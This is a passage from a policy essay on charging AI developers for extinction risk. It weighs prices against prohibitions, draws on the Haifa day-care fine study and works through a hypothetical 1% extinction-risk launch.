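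A risk charge puts human lives under a liability rule, which lets a developer endanger people without their consent as long as it pays the official price. By contrast, a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not put things right by paying compensation.

The best reply is that a property rule would give every person on Earth a veto. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if they already had $50 million. One such person could stop a project that everyone else wanted. No airline could fly under the same rule. Developers also could not bargain with billions of people. A commenter on the essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* points out that bargains also depend on secure property rights, which an AI takeover could abolish.

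Governments have to accept some risks on people's behalf, as they do with flying. That is reasonable when the risk is tiny and the people exposed to it also benefit. It becomes less reasonable as the risk grows, and a government's agreement does not cover people in other countries, who cannot vote out the government that took the money. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason to set a limit on risk that no one can pay to exceed, but not to forbid charging for risks below that limit.

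### When to forbid and when to charge

Some acts seem to call for prohibition, however much someone would pay to do them. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) gave this intuition an economic basis. It defines a price as what someone pays for doing what the law permits, and a sanction as a punishment for doing what the law forbids. Living Economics, a teaching site that summarises the article, compares parking tickets with penalties for drunk driving. Most judges treat a parking ticket as a price and rarely raise it for repeat offenders. They do raise the penalty for repeat drunk drivers, because nobody is supposed to decide that driving drunk is worth the fine.

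Prices work best when officials know the harm and private parties know the benefit. A developer's ordinary risks fit that description fairly well, if officials can measure them. But for extinction, estimates of the harm from one risk unit ran from $3.4 billion to $1,000 trillion, depending on whose lives count.

A sanction is less sensitive to that uncertainty. Suppose a developer would gain $5 billion by adding one more unit. A charge of $3.4 billion, which counts only domestic lives, wouldn't stop it, but a charge of $14 billion, which also counts foreign lives, would. A $100 billion penalty for crossing a ceiling would stop the developer in either case. Officials would still have to set the ceiling correctly, but they wouldn't need an exact figure for the harm beyond it.

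On the other hand, a government can't forbid every act with some chance of ending the world, because almost anything might have a one-in-a-trillion chance. It has to draw a line somewhere, and any line implies a price. If it bans a project that would add ten units of risk and bring $50 billion of benefits, it has valued a unit at $5 billion or more. Working out a shadow price first would at least make such decisions consistent.

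### The day-care fine

Charging for risk might also make people feel entitled to take it. The usual evidence is Gneezy and Rustichini (2000). *A Fine is a Price* reports their study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had one.

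| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine than on guilt. The contract hadn't specified what would happen to parents who were often late, so they might have feared something serious, such as losing their place. Once there was a fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Many readers have instead concluded that parents stopped feeling guilty once they could pay.

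The result may not generalize. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described similar situations to people in online surveys and found that a fine reduced the lateness respondents expected without changing how they judged it morally. But what people predict in a survey may differ from what they do at the end of a working day.

The fine was also small compared with the price of a babysitter, which was 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped lateness. A charge of billions of dollars should likewise deter companies.

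A small charge on AI risk could weaken the restraints that developers and their employees now feel. Developers are somewhat unsure what a government would do to them after a serious near miss, and a charge of a few million dollars might reassure them. Some employees hold back from dangerous work because they think it wrong, and a company that has "paid for its risk" could more easily persuade them to do it. If the charge failed and was repealed, those scruples might not return. To avoid this, the law should state that paying the charge gives no protection from lawsuits, shutdown orders or prosecution.

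### People who will never be born

Paying everyone alive does nothing for the people who would have lived if humanity had survived. A trust fund for future generations wouldn't help them either, because it would pay out only if those generations existed.

A charge can still protect future people by making extinction less likely, and the regulator can count their lives when setting it. The government could also spend the money on reducing other dangers to humanity, which is the closest future people could come to being compensated. A developer that added ten units would pay $34 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions, mostly against pandemics, would cost about $400 million per unit removed, if their guess about its effect is right. At that rate, $34 billion would remove about 85 units.

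Their units refer to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Most of these would leave survivors, so the package would remove fewer units of extinction risk. Cheap precautions would also run out at some point. But below that point, future people could be safer with both the developer's project and the precautions than with neither, as long as the government would not have paid for the precautions anyway.

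### An offer to pay for a 1% chance of extinction

Suppose a developer wants to launch a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, or 10,000 risk units, and offers to pay for the risk in full. At $10 million per life, the developer would owe $34 trillion if only American lives count, which is more than the United States produces in a year. If everyone's life counts, the developer would owe $830 trillion. That is $100,000 for each person on Earth, while the world produces about $15,000 per person each year.

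No developer could pay that in advance, because the goods that people would buy with the money don't exist yet. It could only promise to pay from the wealth its system would create. People would then be compensated only if the system didn't kill them, so the promise would increase what they gain by surviving but not their chance of surviving. Some would gladly accept, but they would also be risking the lives of those who refused. On Jones's calculations, some people should refuse a risk much above 1% even in return for very rapid growth, and Weitzman's formula suggests that no amount of extra consumption would compensate them for a risk beyond about that level.

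A government should turn the offer down, but it can still use a shadow price to decide how long to make the developer wait. Suppose another year of safety research would halve the risk to 0.5%. That would avoid 41.5 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even on the wildly optimistic assumption that the system could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year from the day of its launch, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths that the system could have prevented, so waiting is better.

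The answer is harder if a year's research would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%. Waiting would then avoid 8.3 million expected deaths but, on the same optimistic assumption, still lose 30 million lives. Someone who counts only people now alive should favour launching, while someone who also counts a few future generations should favour waiting. The people at risk should make that choice, through as many of their governments as possible. The developer's willingness to pay should carry little weight, because the company that offers the most may be the one that believes least in the danger.
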